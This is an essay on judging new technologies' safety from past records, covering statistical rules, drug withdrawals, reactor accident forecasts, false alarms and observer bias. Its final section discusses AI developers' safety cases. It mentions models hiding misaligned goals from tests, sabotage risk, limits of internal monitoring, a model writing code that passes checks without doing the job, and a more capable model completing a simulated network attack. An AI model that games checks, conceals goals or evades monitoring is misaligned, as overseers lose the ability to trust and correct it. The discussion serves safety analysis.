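The last column changes because the most worrying failure rate depends on the record. Before the first use, the worst case is a system that fails every time. After 1,000 uses without a failure, that system is ruled out, and even one that fails once in 100 uses would almost certainly have failed already. A system that fails once in a million uses is too safe to matter much. The worst case is in between, with a failure probability of roughly one divided by the number of clean uses, or about 1 in 1,000 here. Such a system is about as dangerous as it could be while still having a fair chance of a clean record.

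Suppose that 80 of 100 systems barely meet their safety claim and the other 20 fail on average once in 1,000 uses. After 1,000 uses each, about 79 of the 80 and 7 of the 20 will have had no failures. A system picked at random from those that haven't failed has a little under a one in 10,000 chance of failing on its next use, and most of that risk comes from the seven.

After 1,000 clean uses, an assessor who knew nothing else about the system would get a risk of about one in 1,000 from Laplace's rule. Being 80% confident in the maker's claim would reduce that about tenfold, and with 99% confidence the risk would be at most about one in 73,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether claims like the maker's are wrong one time in five or one time in a hundred, and Bishop and colleagues urge companies and regulators to find out.

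### How often are careful arguments flawed?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) made an earlier version of the argument in *Probing the Improbable*, about disasters that could kill billions of people. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

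With most risk estimates, one could fairly object that a flaw might just as easily mean the true risk is lower. An estimate of one in a billion, however, has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. One could also object that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

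Ord and colleagues began with retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model gave an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *BMJ* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, and studies that imply hospital staff give the wrong dose 1% to 2% of the time.

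These numbers are easy to misuse, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Most of the 11% were rounding and copying mistakes. A safety report for an American particle collider is an example of the difference between a flawed argument and a false conclusion. Physicists considered whether the machine could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole earth into more strange matter. They put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars we see.

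Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where such disasters are common, so the earth's survival was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed. Their new limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

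A safety claim can be true even if the argument for it is flawed, so someone who puts a retraction rate into the formula for 1 − *p* may be too pessimistic. The retraction rate is more useful as a warning against extreme confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. If there were even a one in a million chance that his reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be one in a trillion, or 10<sup>28</sup> times his upper limit.

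Independent arguments reduce this doubt much faster than a lower risk estimate does. The main safety analysis for that collider argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. It also argued that, if they didn't, any black holes able to swallow the earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

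### New warnings for approved drugs

Medicine has some of the best counts of safety judgments that needed correcting, because regulators record every approval and every later problem. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new "boxed" warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label), or a public safety announcement by the FDA. For half of those 71 drugs, the first event came more than four years after approval.

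*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, an update by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues published in February 2026, found a lower rate. Of 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019, 130 (23%) had such events. The median follow-up was about as long as in the earlier study. The FDA may still find more problems with the drugs in both studies. An older study found that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries.

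Trial size explains much of this. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a reaction that none of 1,000 patients had could still affect about 3,000 of the next million people who take the drug.

How often approvals were wrong depends heavily on what counts as wrong. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 under a program that accepts early signs of benefit. Its broadest category of safety actions includes ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings.

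| Drugs | Later event | Share of drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Any safety action, including ordinary new warnings | 69% |
| Same 52 drugs | New boxed warning | 11.5% |
| Same 52 drugs | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 3.8% |
| 222 new drugs of all kinds | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety announcement | 32% |
| Same 222 drugs | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 1.4% |

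When the FDA approves a drug, it judges that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for certain patients. A new warning shows that doctors lacked important information, but the judgment may still have been right. A withdrawal is much closer to an admission that it was wrong. So 1% to 4% is a better estimate than 32% of how often the claim "this drug's benefits outweigh its risks" is wrong, though it is a minimum because some harms go unnoticed. Something like 23% to 32% is more appropriate for the claim "we already know this drug's serious risks".

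### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers have published numerical predictions that we can compare with what happened. The best known is in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The worst reactor accidents begin with a meltdown, in which the fuel overheats and melts. American reactors of the relevant types had then run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the rule of three, that record could support 95% confidence only that meltdowns happen less than once in 67 reactor-years on average.

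The team therefore calculated the rate from the design. It started with possible failures, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or didn't. It estimated the chance that each system would fail from data on pumps, valves and human errors. It then added up the probabilities of thousands of paths and got an estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. This is about 300 times lower than the limit from the record, so nearly all the confidence in the estimate had to come from the analysis.

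Part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted four years later. American reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by then, and at the predicted rate, the chance of a meltdown in 1,000 reactor-years is about 5%. But the study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. At five times the predicted rate, the chance would have been 22%, so this accident alone was not strong evidence that the true rate was outside the study's stated range.

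The worldwide record is harder to explain as bad luck. In The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, cites one estimate that serious meltdowns have happened once in 3,000 reactor-years and another of once in 1,300 to 3,600. The range depends partly on whether Fukushima, where several reactors failed in 2011, counts as one accident or three. These rates are roughly 6 to 15 times what the 1975 American study predicted. They also cover designs that the study didn't, such as Chernobyl's, so part of the gap may reflect worse reactors rather than a bad forecast.

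The team had acknowledged that it couldn't prove it had included every path to an accident, but thought it was unlikely to have missed an important one. In a later study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed several kinds of failure that engineers had poorly understood in 1975, including leaking pump seals and faults that disable several systems at once. It advised caution about any calculated rate of core damage below one per 100,000 reactor-years, because the calculations might leave something out. In a history on its website, the commission concedes that the 1975 summary presented its low probabilities with too much assurance.

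Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied accidents instead of designs. They searched published sources for events at nuclear facilities that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage, and found 174 between 1946 and 2014. They measured all harm in dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Accidents that cost at least $20 million had become much rarer since the 1970s, but by 2015 there were still 2 or 3 a year for every 1,000 reactors.

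This rate and the 1975 figure measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the prediction was 50 times too low. An accident can cost $20 million without melting any fuel, and some of the 174 happened in mines or fuel factories. But Wheatley and colleagues cite several earlier statistical studies that found that engineers' calculations greatly underestimated the risk of accidents. Specialists in the method reply that many of these calculations deliberately leave out earthquakes, floods and other outside causes. This defends the method, but it is still false to present such a result as the total risk of an accident.

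### "Later reactors are different"

After Fukushima, many experts argued that its old reactors lacked the safety features of newer ones. The industry had also introduced control-room simulators for individual plants in response to Three Mile Island, and Fukushima encouraged designs that can cool a reactor for a long time without outside power. If each accident happened to a kind of plant that nobody would build today, the old accident rate may be of little use in estimating the next plant's risk.

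The 1975 team made this argument before any of these accidents. It warned readers not to multiply its meltdown rate by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because cars and aircraft had become safer with experience and reactors probably would too. It was partly right. Wheatley and colleagues found that costly accidents became much less frequent, and that their median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after. But the largest accidents became more extreme, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events. If total harm depends mostly on one accident in several decades, twenty years without such an accident are weak evidence that total harm has fallen.

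Downer (2013) argues in *Disowning Fukushima* that a better reactor gives little reason to trust the way experts assessed the old one. Before 2011, experts often estimated that each reactor would have one severe accident in 100,000 years. The French manufacturer Areva has used the same general kind of calculation to claim one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its newer EPR design. Although the EPR is a different machine, the relevant reference class for judging Areva's figure is earlier calculations rather than earlier reactors.

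A defender can also admit that the old assessments contained errors, such as underestimating tsunamis, and argue that experts have now corrected them. Downer accepts that assessments improve in this way, but he objects that the public treats each disaster as an exception and then trusts the next set of numbers as much as the last. The claim that the problem has been fixed is itself a safety claim, and people had made it before Fukushima.

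Downer seems right about the reference class, but he is less convincing when he suggests that nobody can usefully calculate such risks. A prediction that is ten times too low can still distinguish a plant that melts down once in 2,000 years from one that does so once in 20. Engineers also don't have to wait for meltdowns to show that their calculations have improved. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. If a model of a new reactor predicts how often pumps fail or the plant loses power, a few years of operation can test those parts of it. Passing would justify more confidence in the model, although it couldn't show that the engineers had thought of every way a meltdown could happen.

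### Which rates belong in the formula

An assessor needs to know from history how often safety claims for new systems are false, and how high the true accident rate can be when they are. Estimating how often they are false requires counting all the claims, including the ones that held up, and deciding in advance what would make a claim false. The systems also need enough use for a false claim to show. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, which the world's roughly 390 reactors would take about 50 years to accumulate.

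The drug studies come closest to supplying the first number, but only for other new drugs and only if "false" is defined the same way. They don't supply the second, because a count of withdrawals doesn't include how many people each drug harmed.

The reactor record, by contrast, covers too few independent predictions to show what share of them are false, but it does show roughly how high the accident rate has been. Suppose someone is 90% confident in Areva's figure of one accident in 1.6 million years, and assumes that if the figure is wrong, the EPR is no worse than the highest historical estimate, one in 1,300. The risk is then at most about one accident in 13,000 years. The 90% is a guess, and a new reactor could have a higher accident rate than the average for past ones. Still, anyone who claims the risk is near one in 1.6 million has to explain why their confidence should be far above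 90%.

Newly certified aircraft types should provide a better rate than either, since airliners make millions of flights and investigators examine every crash. Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that we can "know" jetliners but not reactors. But there seems to be no published count of how many new types have failed to meet the safety claims behind their certification, and a single example such as the 737 MAX doesn't give a percentage for the formula.

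Not having a good estimate of how often safety claims are wrong matters much less when the claims are modest. The example claim for Waymo's new cars was at most one serious crash per 20 million miles, about a quarter of the human rate. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in that claim, and also sure that the cars are no worse than human drivers if it is false. The expected crash rate is then at most about one per 17 million miles, close to the claimed rate. The assessor would still have to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers, but that would take millions of miles of driving instead of billions.

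## Does the history of technology show that new technologies turn out safe?

Warnings of danger can be wrong too, and some people think history shows they usually are. Sarah Guo, a technology investor, told a conference in 2024 that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. On this view, people fear almost every new technology and the fears prove exaggerated, so fear of the next one deserves little weight.

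This argument has some merit. If people raise the alarm about nearly every technology, dangerous or not, we learn almost nothing from an alarm. False alarms also do harm, because people go without useful products while they wait for reassurance. And life expectancy worldwide has roughly doubled since 1900, from the low thirties to the low seventies, which could hardly have happened if most new technologies had been disasters.

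But if an alarm is uninformative, it should not change what we believed before we heard it. If we had good reason to think that one new technology in ten does serious harm, we should still think so. To conclude that the next technology will be safe, we would also need to know that past technologies were safe and that the next one resembles them in whatever made them safe.

### Slow adoption and safety

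The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to AI in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*. The paper lists electricity, fossil fuels, motor vehicles, telecommunications and computing as technologies that did far more good than harm. It names safety, pollution and climate change among the problems they brought, and predicts that AI's risks will be manageable in much the same way, through evolving rules and practices and improvements to the systems. A technology can kill millions of people and still do more good than harm, so the paper isn't claiming that new technologies turn out safe at any stated rate.

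Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that disruptive changes have always become governable in the end, though he thinks AI might still carry extreme risks. His examples of changes that societies absorbed include the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, so the pattern doesn't give much assurance that new technologies will be safe.

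The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, as they have with electricity and the internet, even if its effects are large.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that they expect AI to spread slowly, as electric power did, and for similar reasons. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

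The other part is about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can help where the market fails. They also think organizations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that the arguments about speed and safety hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees with them about jobs but not about danger.

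Slow adoption helps with safety by giving people time to notice a fault before it has spread everywhere, but it doesn't make the fault any less serious. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, where one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

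Slow adoption by organizations also doesn't slow down people who want to misuse AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. They think defenders eventually did so with internet worms and viruses, but only after a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

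The argument that systems have to earn trust in minor tasks is better than a list of past panics, because it gives a reason to expect safety, and critics can examine that reason. Whether good behavior in minor tasks is evidence about behavior in major ones depends on the record of AI models.

### What people feared about trains and electricity

Victorian doctors wrongly speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and cause sudden fits of madness. People also feared crashes and fires, and those fears were justified. In 1842 a train returning to Paris from Versailles derailed and burned, killing more than 50 people, many of them locked in their compartments. In 1889 a runaway train near Armagh, in Ireland, killed about 80, and Parliament made better brakes and signaling compulsory the same year. Around 1890, American railroads were killing more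 than 2,000 of their own workers a year.

The fear of electricity was also partly justified. In October 1889 an electric shock killed a lineman named John Feeks in front of a crowd as he worked on overhead wires in Manhattan. New Yorkers demanded that companies put the wires underground, and the city soon began tearing down the overhead ones. Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current as too deadly for general use, but it became the standard. He seems to have believed it was that dangerous, though his company sold direct current, which gave him a strong reason to mislead.

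There seems to be no record of a serious argument that trains or electricity would end the world. People expected local harm. Some of it happened, but some, such as trains driving passengers mad, did not. These cases don't show how often well-argued warnings of a global catastrophe turn out to be false. The atomic bomb is a closer example. In the 1940s, physicists working on it asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't, which was a much better reason to stop worrying than the fact that some earlier fears about trains had proved false.

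A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Little went wrong on January 1, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, although companies and governments had spent years fixing the software. Some of that work was probably unnecessary, since countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few failures. Their experience is better evidence that the fear was exaggerated than the lack of trouble in countries that prepared more, where the repairs may have prevented failures.

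### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects cases in which officials ignored signs of danger. In a typical case, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999. The first volume, published in 2001, had 14 case studies and drew 12 lessons for decision-makers, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

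The agency's cases can't show how often warnings are right, because the first volume included only correct ones. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, from 2013.

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of authors who thought governments regulated too much. Hansen and Tickner checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, or against national reviews and individual studies where there were no international ones. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had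 acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases out of 88 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | About a third | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| No government acted, or the critics had considered only some of the risks, or reducing one risk would have increased another | Most of the rest | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
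| False alarm | 4 | Warning labels on the sweetener saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

This weakens any argument that relies on lists of past panics. The 88 cases were the best examples critics of regulation had found, and in about a third of them the danger was real. Some of the others weren't groundless either. Hansen and Tickner class the preservative nitrite, which critics had listed among the great unfounded scares, as a trade-off between two risks. Nitrite can form cancer-causing chemicals, but it also prevents botulism, so American regulators kept it. In 1978 they required bacon producers to use less of it and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound. Within a year of the start of a monitoring program,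 nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the suspect chemicals.

But four out of 88 doesn't mean that only 5% of fears are false. The vaccine scare was clearly a false fear, but it isn't among the four because no government stopped vaccinating. The alleged link between coffee and pancreatic cancer is missing for the same reason. Leaving these out makes sense for measuring how often governments overreact, but not for measuring how often people's fears are unfounded.

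The second condition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because proving that something is harmless is difficult. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Some of the unsettled cases may still turn out to be false alarms. A review for the World Health Organization by Karipidis and colleagues (2024) concluded that mobile phones probably don't cause brain tumors.

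A risk can also be real but exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because a US government program found damage to some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high elevations. The same program found no known damage to most forests, so a prediction that acid rain would kill forests everywhere would have been mostly wrong.

Critics such as Cass Sunstein and John Graham object that precaution can be dangerous. Graham points out that the United States stopped building nuclear plants after Three Mile Island and came to depend on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that money was the main reason, since orders for new plants had collapsed before the accident, with only 11 between 1975 and 1978. They also count nuclear waste as a reason for caution. But by most estimates, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity,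 even including accidents. To the extent that fear kept reactors from replacing coal, it was a very harmful mistake, and Hansen and Tickner don't include it among their four false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their count can't support this, because nobody sampled either group of cases at random. In *More or less precaution?*, the agency attributes opposition to precaution partly to vested interests and partly to scientists who demand very strong evidence of harm. That may explain some of the disagreement, but it doesn't show how common false alarms are. To find out, someone would have to list every serious warning from some past period, including the forgotten ones, and check how each turned out.

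### Safe after the accidents

Even if all the fears about past technologies had been exaggerated, the safety of a mature technology would be poor evidence that a new one is safe. Federal figures for American roads show how much safer a mature technology can be than a new one.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 24 | About 13,000 |
| 1966 | 5.5 | About 51,000 |
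| 2013 | 1.09 | About 33,000 |

Driving a mile was about 22 times as deadly in 1921 as in 2013. Deaths per mile fell between 1921 and 1966, but total deaths nearly quadrupled because people drove so much more. By 2013 about 3.6 million Americans had died on the roads.

Several changes together made driving safer. The death rate had already fallen by more than three-quarters by 1966, when Congress first authorized federal safety standards for cars, and seat belts became standard equipment only later that decade. Better roads, traffic lights, driving tests and medical care probably all contributed to the earlier decline.

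Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, clothing factories and early airlines as other industries where companies competed by neglecting safety. In their view, this stopped once regulation made the companies bear the cost. They find this encouraging because it means governments know how to deal with such races. But steamboats and mines were not safe at first, and many people died before governments stepped in.

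Driverless cars have repeated the pattern on a smaller scale. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged another along a San Francisco street in 2023. Uber later gave up its driverless-car unit, and Cruise lost its California permit and then shut down its taxi service. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped determine which companies succeeded. This is plausible, but they compare only four companies, and Uber and Cruise quit only after their cars had hurt people.

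History gives some support to the claim that technologies become safe after people learn from accidents, but not that they are safe from the start. Even learning from accidents requires people to notice the harm, trace it to its cause and be able to force a change. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example where this process has mostly failed, since researchers still dispute which harms it causes. Enough people must also survive the first accidents to learn from them.

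### Disasters that leave no observers

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was, much as a survey of retired soldiers would underestimate the danger of war because it leaves out those who died.

Suppose that each of 1,000 planets has a 50% chance of a huge asteroid impact, and that intelligent life later exists on every planet that isn't hit but on only 10% of those that are. About 500 planets escape impact, and all of them have observers. Of the 500 that are hit, 50 have observers. Observers on 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9%, would therefore find an impact in their planet's past, although the true rate was 50%. The error is larger for deadlier impacts, and if no planet could recover from an impact, no observers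 would find evidence of one on their own planet.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that although nobody could observe a total catastrophe, this doesn't bias our estimates of how common such catastrophes are. If they were common, there would probably be nobody here to observe a clean record either, so our existence is evidence that they are rare.

We can check this with another 1,000 planets, of which 500 are perfectly safe and 500 each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Afterwards, 750 planets still have observers, and 500 of those are safe. An observer who was 50% confident that their planet was safe should therefore become 67% confident. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any clean record with a likelihood ratio of 2, so no special correction is needed.

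Thomas's reply seems right for a single planet that might have ended up with no observers. The shadow returns if the universe is so large that observers were bound to survive somewhere, and if we should reason as though we had been picked at random from all the observers who exist. Every observer would then find a clean record whether total catastrophes were common or rare, so the record would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same difficulty in the safety argument for the particle collider. Philosophers still disagree about whether people should reason as though they were randomly picked observers.

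The dispute matters less for natural risks, because there is other evidence about them. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to calculate how high the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes could be. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humans would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting this long at the first rate, and about a 10% chance at the second.

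These limits cover asteroids, supervolcanoes and any unknown natural danger, as long as it was there all along. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judged that the observer problem was unlikely to change the result much. The limits also agree with how often other mammal species die out, which is a useful check because we would still be here to count those extinctions.

Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are not evidence about dangers that people have only recently created, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and a technology that arrives next year will have no record. By the rule of three, surviving nuclear weapons for 81 years shows with 95% confidence only that their annual probability of causing human extinction is below about 1 in 27. The true risk is surely much lower, but we think so because of what we know about the weapons and their effects,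 not because we have survived for 81 years.

We could also count inventions instead of years, and none so far has wiped us out. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If people have made 100 major inventions and none was a black ball, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the chance that the next one is, even if we ignore the observer problem and assume that the next invention is just like the others. The record would therefore not rule out a risk of destroying civilization as high as 3%, which would be a very good reason to be afraid.

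### What one analogy can do

People who fear a new technology also appeal to history, and those who worry about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons have one narrow purpose, while AI has thousands. They add that software is much harder to detect than uranium, and that private companies lead AI development but governments controlled the early nuclear programs.

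Hatz answers that most uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. Nuclear strategists' precise ideas about deterrence and arms races help researchers describe how rivalry over AI resembles nuclear rivalry and how it differs. Old proposals can also make bold new ones easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

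History can also provide warnings, since a single failure shows that a kind of plan can fail, though not how often. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 proposal, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind.

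None of these uses gives a probability that AI will cause a disaster. Hatz notes that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun to see what else might have happened. Eight decades without a nuclear war could mean that people are good at controlling dangerous technology, or that they have been lucky.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is the better comparison for AI accidents, leaving military uses aside. A reactor accident does most of its harm near the reactor, so countries had little reason to race each other by neglecting safety. This is the reference class problem again, and counting similarities won't solve it. The comparison with nuclear power supports their conclusion about races if the harm from an AI accident would also stay mostly with the country or company that caused it, but not if a faulty system could do damage worldwide.

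Analogies that suggest danger have to meet the same standard, and the swine flu alarm of 1976 shows how they can fail. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million Americans received the vaccine. According to Hansen and Tickner, the vaccination campaign led to some deaths, and the epidemic never came.

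The experts' rule relied on a few known epidemics and was probably biased. A new strain that infected a few soldiers and then died out would have gone unnoticed in most earlier decades, so the strains scientists knew about were mainly the ones that had spread. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few committee members reportedly dismissed the idea during a break because they thought distributing the vaccine would then take too long.

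## Can earlier AI models' records support claims about later ones?

AI developers release new models every few months. Each new model has almost no record of its own, while millions of people have already used earlier models. Developers therefore often rely on the earlier models' records when they argue that a new model is safe.

### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published its version of this argument in detail. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, the company considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might sabotage an organization that used it. The main worry was that the model might be "misaligned", meaning that it pursues goals its makers would reject. The part of Anthropic's reasoning that draws on earlier models comes down to five steps:

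1. People have used earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.5 so widely, including for important work, that if any of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals, Anthropic would "likely expect to have seen warning signs".
2. Anthropic has seen no such signs.
3. Its way of training models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
4. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and abilities.
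5. Opus 4.6 is therefore very unlikely to have such goals.

Anthropic wrote that the argument can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe, because it works only if the earlier model had similar training, wasn't much less capable, and was under close observation. Even then, someone could have tampered with the new model's training data. A model could also be so wary of discovery that it never misbehaved where anyone might notice, and its record would look like a harmless model's. Anthropic thought this very unlikely without some earlier, clumsier failures. The company combined the argument with tests of the new model and evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden its goals from those tests. It didn't consider any of the three sufficient alone.

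In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set conditions under which its conclusions would also cover a later model. These conditions resemble the ones engineers set for components that are proven in use. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

OpenAI has used a looser version of this argument to explain why it releases models gradually. In 2025 it argued that if AI advances in small steps, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This is easier to defend than Anthropic's argument because it uses the earlier model's record to find faults rather than to show that there are none.

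Outside reviewers also give weight to experience. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case and agreed that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 was very low. It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### What heavy use can show

If people have 100 million conversations with a model, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about a hundred times. Some users will complain, and others will post about it online. Anthropic also estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misbehavior in its released models at any time. So if a visible harm is missing from the record of Opus 4.5, that is good evidence that Opus 4.5 rarely causes it, and fairly good evidence that a close successor will rarely cause it either.

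Experience with released models also helps show how well the tests work. Anthropic reports that the less serious problems it saw in these models had generally appeared in testing. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that passed a programmer's checks without doing the job, which testers had seen before release. If tests caught most of the known problems in earlier models, they will probably catch most problems of the same kind in the next one.

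The similarity in training is also relevant. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained misaligned models and found that small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce a model with a consistent or well-hidden bad goal. However, they mostly used models less capable than Opus 4.6.

The record is less informative about rare misbehavior that no user would notice, because detecting it depends on the company's own monitoring. In February, Anthropic's automated monitor covered at least a tenth of Claude's code changes and commands for more than 90% of employees. Employees could also review many commands before they ran, but Anthropic considered this a weak check. Almost all the commands were harmless, so people had stopped reading them carefully.

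### When a new model can do more

If an earlier model was unable to cause some harm, its clean record is no evidence about whether a more capable model would cause it. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported models' results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half the steps on average. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

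Suppose 20 of 100 possible training processes produce models that would carry out such an attack without permission. If none of the models can get more than halfway through an attack, all 100 processes will have the same record of no completed attacks. That record therefore doesn't change the 20% chance that a more capable model from one of these processes would carry one out without permission.

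A model too weak to complete an attack can still attempt one, so a weak model with a tendency to break into systems should make clumsy attempts, and people should catch some of them. The weaker model's record is therefore evidence about a stronger model's tendencies if failed attempts are visible and somebody is looking for them.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic gave "less overall weight" to experience with earlier models when assessing Mythos Preview, because the gain in ability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between previous releases. It also had less confidence in its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, since Mythos Preview was far more capable than the models in those experiments.

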